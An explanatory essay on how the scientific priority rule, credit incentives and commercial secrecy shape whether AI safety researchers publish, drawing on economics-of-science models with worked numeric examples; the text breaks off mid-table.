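# Credit for being first and openness in AI safety research

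## Credit, secrecy and the people who do safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes methods for training models to behave as their developers intend and tests for detecting when they don't. The companies that build the most capable models do a good deal of this work, as do university groups, small nonprofits and people working alone. Much of the value of a result comes from its use by other organisations. If one company finds a training method that makes its model safer, a competitor can't benefit from the method until it learns of it.

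Under the priority rule, a long-standing convention, scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it public first. That credit brings citations, jobs, grants and prizes, so scientists have a personal incentive to publish. Many safety researchers trained in fields that follow the rule, and they still care about credit when they work for companies with secrets to protect. It is hard to say in advance whether the rule makes them more open or more guarded, because it gives them reasons for both.

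### Property in a discovery

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of the rule that credit goes to whoever is first. A scientist cannot own a law of nature or charge others for using it. Stein's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, quote Merton's conclusion that property rights in science "become whittled down to just this one": recognition by others of the scientist's part in producing the result. Others cannot recognise a discovery they have not heard of, so the scientist has to share it to get that recognition.

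Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described the expectation that scientists make their findings available to all. He called it "communism", meaning common ownership of results. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, cites surveys in which more than 90 per cent of scientists recognised this sharing norm. He adds that compliance falls steeply for material too small or too detailed to publish, such as raw data and the particulars of a method.

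Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) argue in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* that science rewards the first discoverer rather than the hardest worker because of what outsiders can observe. Nobody can monitor a scientist's effort well, so anyone paid for effort could slack and claim to have worked hard, whereas peers can check a published success. Rewarding runners-up is also difficult, because once the winner has published, a team that was far from the answer could copy it and claim to have found it independently. The prize therefore goes almost entirely to the winner, even when the margin is tiny. Heesen repeats a remark by the French scientist François Arago, which Merton liked, that questions of priority may depend on minutes.

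A reward like that would leave scientists carrying all the risk of losing a race, and few people without private means could afford to enter one. Universities reduce this risk by paying a salary, largely for teaching, that does not depend on winning. Barba Navaretti and colleagues consider the combination of fixed wage and prize essential to the system. This matters for AI safety because some researchers in the field have no such wage.

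Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, offers a rival explanation of the rule. He sees it as a way to spread effort sensibly among research programmes, and as well suited to cases in which a second success brings society little that the first did not. That premise fits a new theorem better than a safety test. If one team reports that a model deceives its users, confirmation from a separate team is very useful to anyone deciding whether to deploy the model, yet the confirming team can expect only a small share of the credit.

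### Finished results and steps towards them

For a finished result, the priority rule and the sharing norm both encourage publishing. They can conflict earlier, because research often yields intermediate results that are useful in themselves and are also steps towards something larger that others are pursuing. Publishing an intermediate result earns some credit, but it also helps rivals reach the larger result sooner, and they may scoop the researcher who helped them.

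Scientists understood this problem before they had journals. In 1610 Galileo announced his sighting of Saturn as a "triple star" in an anagram, so that he could later prove the date of his observation but his rivals could not read it in the meantime. The physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes instead published the theory of the laser before anyone had built a working one. Heesen judges that they lost the race to build it at least partly because their paper spurred other teams on.

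In a 2017 paper that Heesen quotes and disputes, the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that scientists and society both want a discovery published once it has been made. Before then, he argued, scientists want to keep their data, techniques and half-formed hypotheses private, even though sharing would speed up research most at that stage. Heesen replies that intermediate results earn credit in their own right. Whether that credit is large enough to outweigh the lost head start is a question for formal models.

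Waiting to publish is also risky, though. In a memoir passage that Stein quotes, Svante Pääbo, the geneticist who led the sequencing of the Neanderthal genome, complained that a team that does every analysis needed for the complete story may be beaten into print. The team with the better paper then looks as if it is "mopping up the details". Fear of being scooped can thus make one researcher hold back a result and another publish before checking it fully.

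### Paying in credit and paying in profit

Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrasted scientists, who add to a common stock of knowledge, with a technological community concerned with the income that private parties can draw from discoveries. Open science rewards researchers with credit, which requires disclosure, whereas a company does research for profit, and its profit from an idea usually shrinks when competitors have it too.

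Dasgupta and David (1994) concluded in *Toward a New Economics of Science* that the institutions of open science allocate effort imperfectly but serve the long-run growth of knowledge well, though they are quite unsuited to extracting the most income from existing knowledge. They thought that open science and commercial research benefit each other and that neither should replace the other. They also warned that this arrangement may be more fragile than people suppose if funding for open science falls.

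On this account, the two systems differ in what happens to the findings, not in subject matter or source of funding. Barba Navaretti and colleagues count a government military laboratory as part of "Technology" because it keeps its results secret, even though taxpayers fund it. By the same test, a company can take part in both systems. Its safety team is doing open science if it publishes its methods in full, even if another team at the company keeps its training recipes private.

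The case for openness is strong where many organisations face the same problem. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science" and the Balance between Private Property*, says that openness lets other researchers check a finding quickly, reduces duplicated work, and brings knowledge to people with skills or equipment the discoverer lacks. He also observes that people trust results less when the methods are hidden. These points all apply to a lab's claim that its model is safe.

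But a firm can lose its lead even by disclosing very little. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, discovered the transistor in late December 1947. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite an estimate that some twenty-five organisations could have made a transistor just from knowing that it was possible. The inventors, John Bardeen and William Brattain, wanted to establish their priority in a physics journal, while the company wanted time to understand the device and prepare patent applications. Bell Laboratories filed the first application in February 1948 and kept the discovery secret for about seven months in all, until just before the inventors' paper appeared.

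Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, treat this conflict between a firm and its scientists as a matter for bargaining. Scientists value openness enough to give something up for it. Stein summarises a 2004 study by Scott Stern in which biologists leaving postdoctoral posts with several job offers appeared to accept about 20 per cent less pay in exchange for more scientific freedom, including permission to publish. The figure may not carry over to AI researchers, but they plausibly make the same kind of trade, which gives a company a commercial reason to let its staff collect credit.

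### Who does the research

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. A lab and its employees have different interests in publishing safety research. Publishing helps the company recruit and may earn it trust among customers and regulators, but it risks giving competitors a useful method or giving critics an admission to use against it. Employees gain a public record that future employers can read, but only if their work is published. The company's publication policy determines which of these interests prevails in a given case.

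Merton's account fits academics best. Publishing brings them promotion, grants and students, and they still have a salary if someone else publishes first. They worry particularly about speed, because when a professor publishes a promising first step, a lab with far more computing power and direct access to the models could develop it faster. Academics who depend on a lab for access or money also have reason to consider how the lab will react to a paper.

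Independent researchers work outside both the labs and the universities, alone or in a nonprofit. Credit probably matters more to them than their distance from academia suggests, because they have no famous institution to vouch for them and funders need some way to judge them. Many live from grant to grant, with little or none of the fixed salary that makes scientific races bearable. An independent researcher who spends a year on a result that a faster team publishes first may also lose the next grant. But some entered the field because they fear what AI may do, and would be happy for a lab to take up their ideas.

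That last motive exists in all three groups. An argument about credit requires only that researchers respond to credit somewhat, so that a change in the reward changes what some of them do.

### What there is to share

"Safety finding" covers things that have little in common as far as incentives go.

Of the things safety research produces, a technique for making AI systems safer is most like an ordinary scientific discovery. Several teams may be working on it at the same time, the first to publish gets the credit, and an early version can help a rival finish. The technique may also have commercial value. A method that makes a model follow its developers' intentions more reliably probably makes a better product, so a lab can have a profit motive to keep work it describes as safety research secret.

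A lab that finds a flaw in its own model often faces no race to publish. Before release, only the developer and the testers it has let in can examine the model, so nobody else can scoop them, and the priority rule puts little pressure on the lab to publish quickly. Employees may still want credit for an interesting discovery, but the embarrassment falls on the company. After release, the pressure increases because outsiders can find the flaw and announce it themselves.

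A *flaw in someone else's model* is the opposite case. Anyone with access might find it, and the finder isn't embarrassed by it. Finders have a strong incentive to publish quickly to get credit, perhaps too quickly for users' good if the flaw becomes public before the developer can repair it. Security researchers customarily handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after an agreed time. The finder then has to trust that nobody else will publish during the wait.

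Reports of *incidents*, events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, can be very useful to other developers. But they earn little credit, because describing what went wrong in one case rarely counts as a discovery. The organisation that knows the details also often has the most to lose from sharing them. Larger rewards for originality would do little to encourage such reports.

### Other reasons to stay silent

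Withholding means not publishing a finding, publishing it late, or leaving out what others need to use it. One cause is fear of being scooped. Withholding for this reason is recognisable because it should end once the researcher has published the larger result. Withholding for other reasons ends differently.

| Reason | Whom it affects most | What might end the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Frontier labs with a commercially useful technique | Competitors work out the method themselves |
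| Reputation | Labs with flaws or incidents in their own products | The news gets out anyway, or competitors report theirs too |
| Legal exposure | Labs that fear lawsuits or regulators; outsiders whose tests may breach a lab's terms of use | A settlement, or a promise not to sue |
| Danger of misuse | Anyone whose finding would help an attacker | Developers repair the flaw |
| Cost of writing up | Researchers with urgent work and little time | More time, or a shorter format that still earns credit |

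An outsider can seldom tell from a lab's unpublished work why the lab held it back. A company may worry about misuse and also be glad to keep a method from its competitors. Even the researchers involved may not know which reason was decisive. An embargo, a fixed delay before staff may publish, can serve several purposes at once. So a count of unpublished papers is weak evidence about the role of credit unless something else rules out the other explanations.

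Does a larger reward for being first lead safety researchers to share more, share earlier, or share less? To answer this, it helps to compare two researchers who have the same finding, the same employer (or none), the same lawyers and the same worries about misuse, and who differ only in how much they stand to gain from being first. The one with more to gain might release findings that the other would never have written up, or release the same findings sooner. She might publish the main result early but keep the code back for her next paper, which would be faster but less open. Or she might say nothing until the whole project was done.

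## Models of researchers who work for credit

Philosophers and economists have modeled this comparison mathematically. The researcher in their models wants only to get as much credit as possible. She has no employer, no fear of misuse and no wish to help anyone. This is unrealistic, but it separates credit from the other reasons for silence, since such a researcher would share her findings only for credit. The models also leave out the money a company can make from a secret, which changes the calculation for frontier labs.

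### A contract to share

In the least hopeful of these models, only the finished discovery earns credit. *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (Strevens, 2017) considers research teams competing for one discovery, with all the credit going to the first team to make it. Each team may fail to make the discovery, but information from a rival improves its chance of succeeding. Strevens compares several ways this could happen, such as bringing each team's success forward by the same amount of time or speeding up every team by the same factor. In each case, sharing doesn't change the odds of coming first when both teams would have succeeded anyway, and it makes it less likely that nobody succeeds.

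An example with invented numbers shows why he thinks scientists need a contract to get this benefit. Suppose two teams each have an independent 50 per cent chance of eventual success, and each is equally likely to be first if both would succeed. Each wins the credit with probability 0.375, which is the 0.25 chance that it alone succeeds plus half of the 0.25 chance that both do. Now suppose that reading a rival's notes raises a team's chance of success to 60 per cent. If both teams share their notes, each wins with probability 0.42. If only one shares, the team that keeps its notes private wins with probability 0.45, and the team that shares wins with probability 0.35, less than the 0.375 it would have if neither shared.

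Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each team does better by hiding, whatever the other does, but both would rather everyone shared than everyone hid. Strevens concludes that all the teams would be willing to sign a contract to share, and he interprets Merton's sharing norm as such a contract. He concedes that they might all prefer other bargains to secrecy too. For example, a strong team could demand that weaker teams reveal more, but he expects such terms to take too much effort to negotiate.

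The argument has two weaknesses when applied to AI safety. A contract to share has to be policed, and outsiders can't see what a lab has left unpublished. The result also depends on shared information helping the teams about equally. If a university group's ideas help a better-equipped lab more than the lab's ideas help the group, sharing lowers the group's chance of being first, and the group may have no selfish reason to sign. Two labs of similar size come closer to the case Strevens describes.

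### Credit for a step on the way

Discoveries often come in pieces that a journal would accept separately. Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, gives each piece its own credit and asks when a scientist should publish it. His leading example is the laser. Schawlow and Townes applied for a patent in 1958, at about the time they published the theory. Another scientist, Gordon Gould, filed a similar application in March 1959, and the patent office turned him down because theirs had come first. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in May 1960. If Schawlow and Townes had kept quiet until they had a working device, they might have lost credit for the theory to Gould and still lost the race to build the laser to Maiman.

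A small example makes the trade-off exact. Ana and Ben are each working on the same two-step project. The time either of them needs for a step follows an exponential distribution, with the same average for both people and both steps. This means that however long Ben has been working on a step, his expected remaining time is the same as when he began. The first to publish step 1 earns credit c1, and the first to publish step 2 earns c2. Ana has just finished step 1, but Ben has not. Ben publishes each result as soon as he finds it.

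If Ana publishes, she gets c1 for certain. Ben reads her paper and they start step 2 together. Since they are equally fast, she wins it half the time, so her expected credit is

c1 + c2/2.

If she hides her result, she starts step 2 while Ben is still on step 1. Each is equally likely to finish next. Half the time it is Ana, who then publishes both steps and collects c1 + c2. This possibility contributes c1/2 + c2/2 to her expected credit. The other half of the time Ben finishes step 1 and publishes it. Ana loses c1, Ben draws level with her, and she has an even chance of winning step 2. That is worth c2/2 to her when it happens, and it happens half the time, so it contributes c2/4. Her expected credit from hiding is therefore

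c1/2 + 3c2/4.

Secrecy raises her chance of winning step 2 from one half to three quarters, but it cuts her chance of getting credit for step 1 from certainty to one half. She gives up half of c1 to gain a quarter of c2, so sharing wins only if c1 is more than half of c2. With c2 set at 1, the sums come out like this:

| Credit for step 1 | Ana shares | Ana hides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
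| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, step 1 earns Ana so little credit that she would be better off saying nothing, even though her finding is just as useful to Ben as in the top row.

Ben will publish at once if he knows that Ana already has step 1, because publishing it teaches her nothing and secures him c1. If he doesn't know, he may hide step 1 too, but Ana's best choice remains the same. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016), the full version of a 2014 conference paper, explains why for two identical researchers. The total credit is fixed, so whatever one gains the other loses. If a researcher who hides gets less than half the credit against one who shares, the one who shares must get more than half.

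Boyer derives nearly the same threshold from a different model. He divides time into intervals, and in each one a scientist completes her current step with probability p. She should hide the first of two steps if the second earns more than (2 − p)/(1 − p) times as much credit. When research is hard, p is small and this factor is close to 2, as it is for Ana. If the steps earn equal credit but differ in difficulty, she should hide the first when the second is more than about twice as easy. If all the steps are alike, she does better to publish each one immediately than to save everything for the end, however many steps there are.

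Boyer assumes that a rival can catch up completely by reading the paper, which biases the model against publishing. But he compares only publishing every step immediately with publishing nothing until the end, and the scientist must commit to one of these plans at the start. He acknowledges that his theorems do not cover a scientist who adapts her plan to what her rival does.

### Equal pay for every hour

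Heesen allows any number of researchers, with different talents, and any number of steps of unequal difficulty. He also lets each of them decide afresh after every step. His main assumption, which he calls Proportional Credit, sets credit against speed. Let λ be the rate at which a particular researcher gets through a particular step, so that she expects the step to take a time 1/λ. For every researcher, and for any two steps of the project, he requires that

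(credit × λ) for the earlier step ≥ (credit × λ) for the later step.

Credit times λ is the credit she can expect per unit of working time. So the condition means that no later step may bring her credit at a higher expected rate than an earlier one. Credit exactly in proportion to difficulty satisfies it, and so does any scheme that gives earlier steps more credit relative to their difficulty than later ones.

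Banerjee and colleagues proved that when credit matches difficulty, immediate sharing by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour. Heesen (2017), in *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game*, later proved that this equilibrium is strict, so anyone who departs from it loses credit, and unique, so no other pattern of behaviour is stable. On these assumptions, credit-seekers need no contract to make them share, because each has a selfish reason to do so.

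In one of Heesen's examples, two researchers compete over two equally hard steps, each worth 16 units of credit, and one works three times as fast as the other. If both publish, the fast researcher can expect 24 units and the slow one 8. The fast researcher would prefer that both hide their work, since she could then expect 27. But the slow one could then expect only 5, which he could raise to 8.75 by publishing. If he publishes, she does better by publishing too, because she can expect 24 rather than 23.25.

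In another example, the two researchers are equally fast and the steps earn equal credit, but step 2 takes a third as long as step 1, so it earns credit three times as fast. The only equilibrium is for both to hide. Each then expects 16 units of credit, the same as if both shared.

Secrecy hurts everyone else because the researchers repeat each other's work. If each step of Ana and Ben's project takes one person a year on average, the pair finish in an average of one year when they share and fifteen months when both hide their work. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that secrecy can lengthen a project by a factor proportional to the number of researchers working on it.

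This gives Heesen a way to test his account against Strevens's. If sharing is a contract among rivals, direct rivals should complain most when someone withholds a result. In Heesen's model, rivals benefit from that mistake, and the researchers with reason to complain are those in neighbouring fields who are waiting for the result. He does not report which group complains more. He does show that his result doesn't require researchers to be good at calculation. Researchers who occasionally try the other strategy, and keep it if it brings them more credit, will learn to share nearly all the time.

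Heesen supports the assumption of exponential waiting times by citing studies in which the output of inventors and of scientists in several fields fits the statistical pattern it implies. Still, the assumption suits the search for an idea better than an experiment with a schedule. If Ana hears that Ben's experiment on step 1 ends next week, her lead is worth little, and she has more reason to publish than the formula implies.

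### Strong and weak competitors

Sharing can survive even when an early step earns somewhat less credit than its difficulty warrants. Banerjee and colleagues prove that sharing remains an equilibrium, though perhaps not the only one, if the hourly rate for each earlier step is at least a certain fraction of the rate for any later one. That fraction is the ablest researcher's share of the total ability in the race. For Ana and Ben it is one half, which gives the threshold in the table. For ten equal researchers it is one tenth, because keeping a step secret helps less when nine other people may publish it first.

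Ana's calculation also works for unequal competitors. Take a researcher who has a share *a* of the total ability, facing two equally hard steps and rivals who all share. Her expected credit from sharing exceeds her expected credit from hiding by

(1 − a)(c1 − a·c2).

An independent researcher with a tenth of the ability should publish step 1 if it earns more than a tenth of the credit for step 2, while a frontier lab with nine tenths, thanks to its computers and model access, should publish only if step 1 earns more than nine tenths as much. The weaker party therefore has more reason than the leader to publish early.

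When *a* is very close to 1, the expression is close to zero. A lab is in this position when only it can examine its unreleased model, so credit gives it hardly any reason to hurry or to hide its work.

All of these results assume that once Ana publishes, Ben knows everything she knows. But real papers often leave out code, data or the tricks that made an experiment work. Suppose Ana can earn all of c1 with a paper too vague to build on, so that Ben must work out step 1 himself before starting step 2. Her expected credit is then c1 + 3c2/4. If c1 and c2 are both 1, that is 1.75, more than she would expect from either honest sharing or complete secrecy.

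So a researcher can follow the credit incentive and still withhold what others need. Heesen limits his explanation to publishable results for much the same reason, and he proposes giving credit for the crucial details too. In AI safety, this might mean that reviewers reject papers submitted without code, or that other researchers cite the code separately. Either change would reduce the advantage of publishing a vague paper.

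### When early sharing slows or misleads a field

In these models, faster publication usually means faster progress because every researcher stays until the end. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) allows researchers to leave. Working on a problem requires setup and takes a scientist away from her ordinary research, so she joins each stage only if she expects a net gain.

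In one example, two microbiologists work on a two-stage problem, and one has more skill and equipment than the other. The first stage earns 60 and the second 30. Both scientists join the first stage and publish as soon as they solve it. If the second stage costs 5 to set up, both continue. If it costs 6, the weaker scientist drops out and the stronger one has to finish alone.

If only the complete solution is publishable, the weaker scientist can win 90 or nothing, and does better by staying for both stages. The two scientists duplicate each other's work on the first stage, but they compete in both stages and on average finish slightly sooner. Bergstrom and colleagues put the value to society at 55.28, compared with 51.03 when partial results are shared openly.

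The difference is small and the numbers are invented, so the example shows only that openness can backfire. But the same thing could plausibly happen in AI safety. Once the exciting first result on a topic is public, a university group may see that the remaining work favours a lab with more computing power, and switch to another topic. Grants for the later stages would lower the group's costs and keep it working on the topic without secrecy.

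Early sharing can also spread mistakes. Angere and Olsson (2017), in *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, simulated groups of inquirers trying to work out whether a single claim was true. Each inquirer gathers evidence, updates a degree of belief and tells others "true" or "false" once confident enough. When inquirers could share without restriction, more communication made the groups less accurate. Groups that never communicated moved towards the truth about five times as far, on average, as groups in which everyone could communicate with everyone else.

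The damage came largely from repetition. A few inquirers who started out wrong could announce their opinion repeatedly until others distrusted their own correct evidence. Angere and Olsson then allowed an inquirer to repeat a claim only after finding new support for it in her own research. Under this rule, extra communication no longer reduced average accuracy, and the best results came when inquirers spoke only if they were about 99 per cent sure. Even with the rule, however, majority opinion was usually most accurate when inquirers communicated little or not at all.

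They take this as a reason to doubt the common advice to young scholars to "publish early, publish often". It is weaker evidence against sharing data, because the simulated inquirers exchange only their verdicts and cannot inspect one another's evidence, whereas readers can inspect the evidence in a paper that includes its methods. The simulation is a better model of a rumour that some training method works than of a paper with code attached. It does not include credit, but an incentive to publish every step immediately may lead to early, half-checked verdicts like the ones it models.

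### Does safety work pay by the hour?

Heesen himself doubts that credit always follows difficulty. He notes that scientists tend to reward a contribution for its value to others, and that the person who finishes the last stage may get an outsized share. How AI safety researchers divide credit is largely guesswork, but his condition identifies the relevant comparison, which is between the credit a piece of work earns per month of effort and the credit per month for whatever it leads to.

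New techniques often seem to earn too little credit for the work they take, compared with later demonstrations. A small group might work out a training method on a small model, after which a lab shows that it works on a model that millions of people use. The lab's demonstration gets the attention, though a lab that already has the equipment may need less time for it than the group needed for the idea. The researchers most likely to hide an early technique are therefore those who could plausibly do the demonstration themselves, because they have a reason to wait until they have done it. A group with no realistic chance of doing it gives up nothing by publishing.

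Researchers who work for credit also have little reason to publish *negative results*. Finding out that a method fails to make an AI model more honest can take as long as finding one that works, and publishing the failure would save other teams months. But few people cite negative results, so the author would get little credit while giving her rivals a useful warning. In the model, she should therefore keep the result to herself. In practice, she may simply never write it up, without thinking about her rivals at all.

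Replications earn little credit, and the main effect is that researchers carry out too few of them. Researchers have little to hide, because the finding is already public. A failed replication, however, is itself a discovery and can earn a good deal of attention.

For evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do or tends to do, the two steps are usually building the test and running it. Building might take months and running a few days. If the findings earn as much credit as the test, running it earns far more credit per hour, and a builder who works for credit does better to keep the test private until she can publish results with it. If two teams are equally fast and building takes three times as long as running, building would have to earn more than one and a half times as much credit as running to make immediate sharing worthwhile. A test that becomes a standard benchmark might well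 earn that much in citations, but one built to examine a single model probably won't.

Many safety researchers also post early work on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a post needs less polish than a journal article and carries a public date. Boyer imagined something similar, a new journal that accepts half-steps. If each half earns half the credit for half the work, his theorems favour publishing the halves as well. Where credit is uneven, he expects researchers to save up small pieces and publish them with a more rewarding step.

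The credit a researcher gets for a forum post depends on who evaluates it. A university's hiring committee may ignore the post, while a grant-maker who reads the forum may value it nearly as much as a paper. Heesen's model assigns each step the same credit for everyone, an assumption that fails here. Even with the same early finding and equal speed, an academic could do better to wait for the paper and an independent researcher to post at once. If independents turn out to be more open with early work, this difference in credit could explain it, even if they are no more generous.

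Researchers with fewer connections may have more trouble getting credit for their discoveries. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider argue that a scientific community gives prestige to whoever most of its members come to associate with a discovery, and that news travels through social networks that favour the well connected. For example, Grete Hermann found a flaw in an influential proof about quantum mechanics in 1935 but had no impact at the time, while John Bell became famous for finding the same flaw in 1964. In their model, well-connected researchers can accumulate prestige without being better or faster than others, and without anyone being biased against the rest.

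Obscurity makes hiding more attractive if it reduces the credit for small results proportionally more than the credit for finished ones. This seems likely, since a striking demonstration can spread without a well-known name attached. An independent researcher would then lose most of c1 but keep much of c2. If obscurity instead reduces the credit for every step by the same proportion, the comparison between c1 and c2 doesn't change.

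Banerjee and colleagues would repair such imbalances by dividing a large project into many small tasks and giving credit for each according to its difficulty. They point to Polymath, a project in which mathematicians solve open problems together online, in public. Polymath published its first results under a collective pseudonym, and its wiki later began to record who had contributed what. With a similar record, safety researchers could get credit for dead ends and for building tests, though somebody would have to judge how hard each piece of work was.

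### Rushed work and scoop protection

*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) describes a computer simulation in which scientists can cut corners to publish first. The models above rule this out because each step is either finished or unfinished. In the simulation, each scientist decides how much data to collect before publishing. A larger sample gives a more reliable answer but takes longer to collect, which gives rivals more time to publish first. Later generations tend to copy the strategies of successful scientists. When the rewards for being first were large, the population drifted towards small samples and unreliable findings.

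Tiokhin recounts in the essay *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* that one reviewer thought the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions". But real people behave in much the same way. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, 260 participants uncovered tiles one at a time to guess which of two colours was more common. Those racing an opponent uncovered three or four fewer tiles per guess and were right about 7 percentage points less often. *Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, found a similar pattern in records of protein research. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists probably exaggerate how much being scooped will harm them, and this fear may make the problem worse.

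Some publishers, including PLOS and eLife, try to reduce the pressure to publish first by offering *scoop protection*, which means their journals accept a result even if a rival has recently published the same one. Scientists who are scooped still get a paper and some credit, so they have less to lose by taking extra time to check their work. In the simulation, scoop protection led scientists to collect larger samples.

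Tiokhin nevertheless called the reform "no panacea" in Lab Manager's *Reforming the 'Scoop' System That Hurts Science*. When late papers still bring a reward, some scientists keep working on questions that others have already answered several times, and the community investigates fewer questions. That drawback could be worth accepting in AI safety, because a second or third test of the same model is so useful.

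In the simulation, larger rewards for negative results made research worse, even though they seem an obvious remedy for the neglect of dead ends. Scientists earned the same for a negative result whether their study was large or small, so they ran many small studies, which often missed real effects. In safety testing, if a tester earns credit for reporting that a model shows no dangerous behaviour, the easiest way to earn it is to run a test too weak to find any. The credit should therefore depend on evidence that the test would have caught the behaviour.

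Tiokhin and colleagues found that research quality improved in their model when studies took more work to start. For instance, asking scientists to register a study publicly before they begin makes it less rewarding to produce many weak ones. It also slows research down, which is a problem for anyone testing an AI model that a company plans to release within a month.

Scoop protection may also weaken the incentive to share intermediate results, which the simulated scientists did not have. Suppose that a journal's protection is worth half the usual credit and that both of Ana's steps earn 1. Sharing step 1 still brings her 1.5. If she hides it and Ben publishes first, she can now submit her own version for half the credit for step 1. The chance of this is one half, so her expected credit from hiding rises by a quarter, from 1.25 to 1.5, and she no longer has any reason to publish step 1 at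 once. This calculation ignores protection for whoever loses step 2, who would still have to finish the work before the journal's deadline. Protection is therefore better suited to finished safety tests, where a careful second result is useful, than to the early steps of a new technique, which other researchers need to see as soon as possible.

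## Models of companies that weigh credit against secrecy

Ana, the researcher in the two-step example, could publish whenever she liked. If she worked for a frontier lab, her employer would have a say in when she published, and it would care about profit as well as credit. Economists have studied this situation mostly in drug and biotechnology companies, where many scientists want to publish and imitators can do a lot of damage.

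### Why a company publishes at all

Permission to publish partly substitutes for salary. The trade-off is hard to measure because the best scientists may get both higher salaries and more freedom. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) addressed this problem by comparing different job offers to the same person, and estimated that biologists accept about 20 per cent less pay for scientific freedom. The result held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers within individuals.

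That average conceals large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. Candidates who wanted to earn their peers' recognition or contribute to society required more pay to give up publishing, and those who cared more about money required less.

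Balsmeier and Pellens (2016), in *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, raise a related doubt about how much of the pay gap between universities and industry is a cost of being an academic. The gap shrinks from 28 to 13 per cent once they account for differences between the people who choose each career, so around half of it may reflect those differences.

A company could keep its results secret fairly cheaply by hiring people who don't mind secrecy. In *The Price of Silence*, which draws on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach point out that this might leave the company with a weaker staff, because the abler scientists tended to care more about publishing. They also note that scientists who publish mainly to impress future employers may accept less pay now and then ask for more later, or leave. AI safety researchers who joined the field to reduce harm to society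 would probably want more pay than most to give up publishing, unless they think publication itself would be harmful.

Recruitment is only one reason companies publish. In *Why do firms publish?*, Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies and found that about a third discussed hiring and keeping researchers, a similar number discussed access to outside knowledge, and about a quarter discussed reputation. These figures measure how often scholars mention a motive, which may differ from how much it matters to companies. Still, the motives are plausible. For example, a paper about a problem the company can't solve may get university researchers to work on it, and academics are more willing to share unpublished material with people who share theirs.

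Companies also publish to spread their technical standards, since products that follow a common standard work together more easily and cost less to adopt. A frontier lab might similarly publish a safety test, hoping regulators and competitors will adopt it. The lab would then face a test that its staff understand well and its models probably already pass.

### Bargaining over a paper

Gans and colleagues model one scientist and one company who bargain over pay, how much to publish, and whether to take out a patent. The scientist wants money and recognition, and publishing more brings more recognition. The company's profit falls by more than half if an imitator enters the market, and publishing makes that more likely. Since they can adjust the scientist's pay to share any gain, the two agree to publish if

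value of recognition to the scientist > added chance of imitation × profit lost to an imitator.

Suppose the company would earn 100 without an imitator and 40 with one, and publishing would raise the chance of imitation from 20 to 40 per cent. Publishing then costs the company 12 in expected profit. If the scientist values the recognition at 10, the two keep the result secret, because the recognition is worth less than the lost profit. But if a patent would stop half the imitators, publishing raises the chance of imitation only from 10 to 20 per cent and costs the company 6. They then publish, and with equal bargaining power the scientist accepts 8 less in pay. The scientist gains recognition worth 10 for that 8, and the company saves 8 in pay but loses 6 in expected profit, so each is better off by 2.

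This helps explain why drug companies, whose patents are strong, publish more than companies in many other industries. If firms published only to save on wages, we would expect them to publish most where patents are weak and matter least to profits. Gans and colleagues add that a patent already reveals part of the invention, so a paper on the same invention reveals less that is new.

Patents probably protect AI training methods less well, because it is hard to prove how a competitor trained its model. Other obstacles to imitation could protect a lab instead. A lab can publish a method without making it easy to copy if the method works only with enormous computing power or with data the lab keeps private.

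The bargain also depends on what other researchers do later. In 2009 Mukherjee and Stern modelled the choice between disclosure and secrecy over time, but without patents or bargaining over terms. Gans and colleagues include patents and bargaining in an extended version of their model, in which scientists also care about citations. A scientist can collect citations only if later researchers also publish. Suppose citations account for half of the recognition in the example, or 5 out of 10. If the scientist expects later researchers to keep their follow-up work secret, recognition is worth only 5. That is less than the 6 that publishing costs, so she and the company choose secrecy despite the patent.

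Open science can give way to secrecy even if researchers like publishing as much as before, because each researcher who stops publishing removes some of the citations that made publishing worthwhile for others. If one large lab stopped publishing its safety research, staff at other labs would lose some of the most visible citations they could have received, and their employers would have less reason to let them publish.

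### Adding a commercial loss to Ana's choice

In the bargaining model, the scientist gets her recognition whether or not somebody else publishes first. Ana's example has a race but no employer, so it is useful to combine the two. When each step earns one unit of credit, Ana expects 1.5 units if she publishes step 1 immediately and 1.25 if she hides it. Now let a lab employ her and value each unit of credit at w dollars, because credit helps it to recruit, hold down pay and build a reputation. Let k be the profit it expects to lose by giving rivals step 1 now instead of waiting. The lab publishes only if

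1.5w − k > 1.25w, which means 0.25w > k.

If a unit of credit is worth $8 million to the lab, it will publish only if the commercial loss, k, is below $2 million. This loss can be small even for a very valuable method. If competitors are going to work the method out next month anyway, the lab loses only a month's advantage.

The lab's strength matters a great deal. If it has a share *a* of the total ability in the race, the credit it gains by publishing two equally hard and equally rewarded steps as it finishes them, instead of hiding the first, is (1 − a)². With w at $8 million, the results are:

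| Share of total ability | Credit gained by publishing step 1 | Largest commercial loss the lab would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | $6.48 million |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $2 million |
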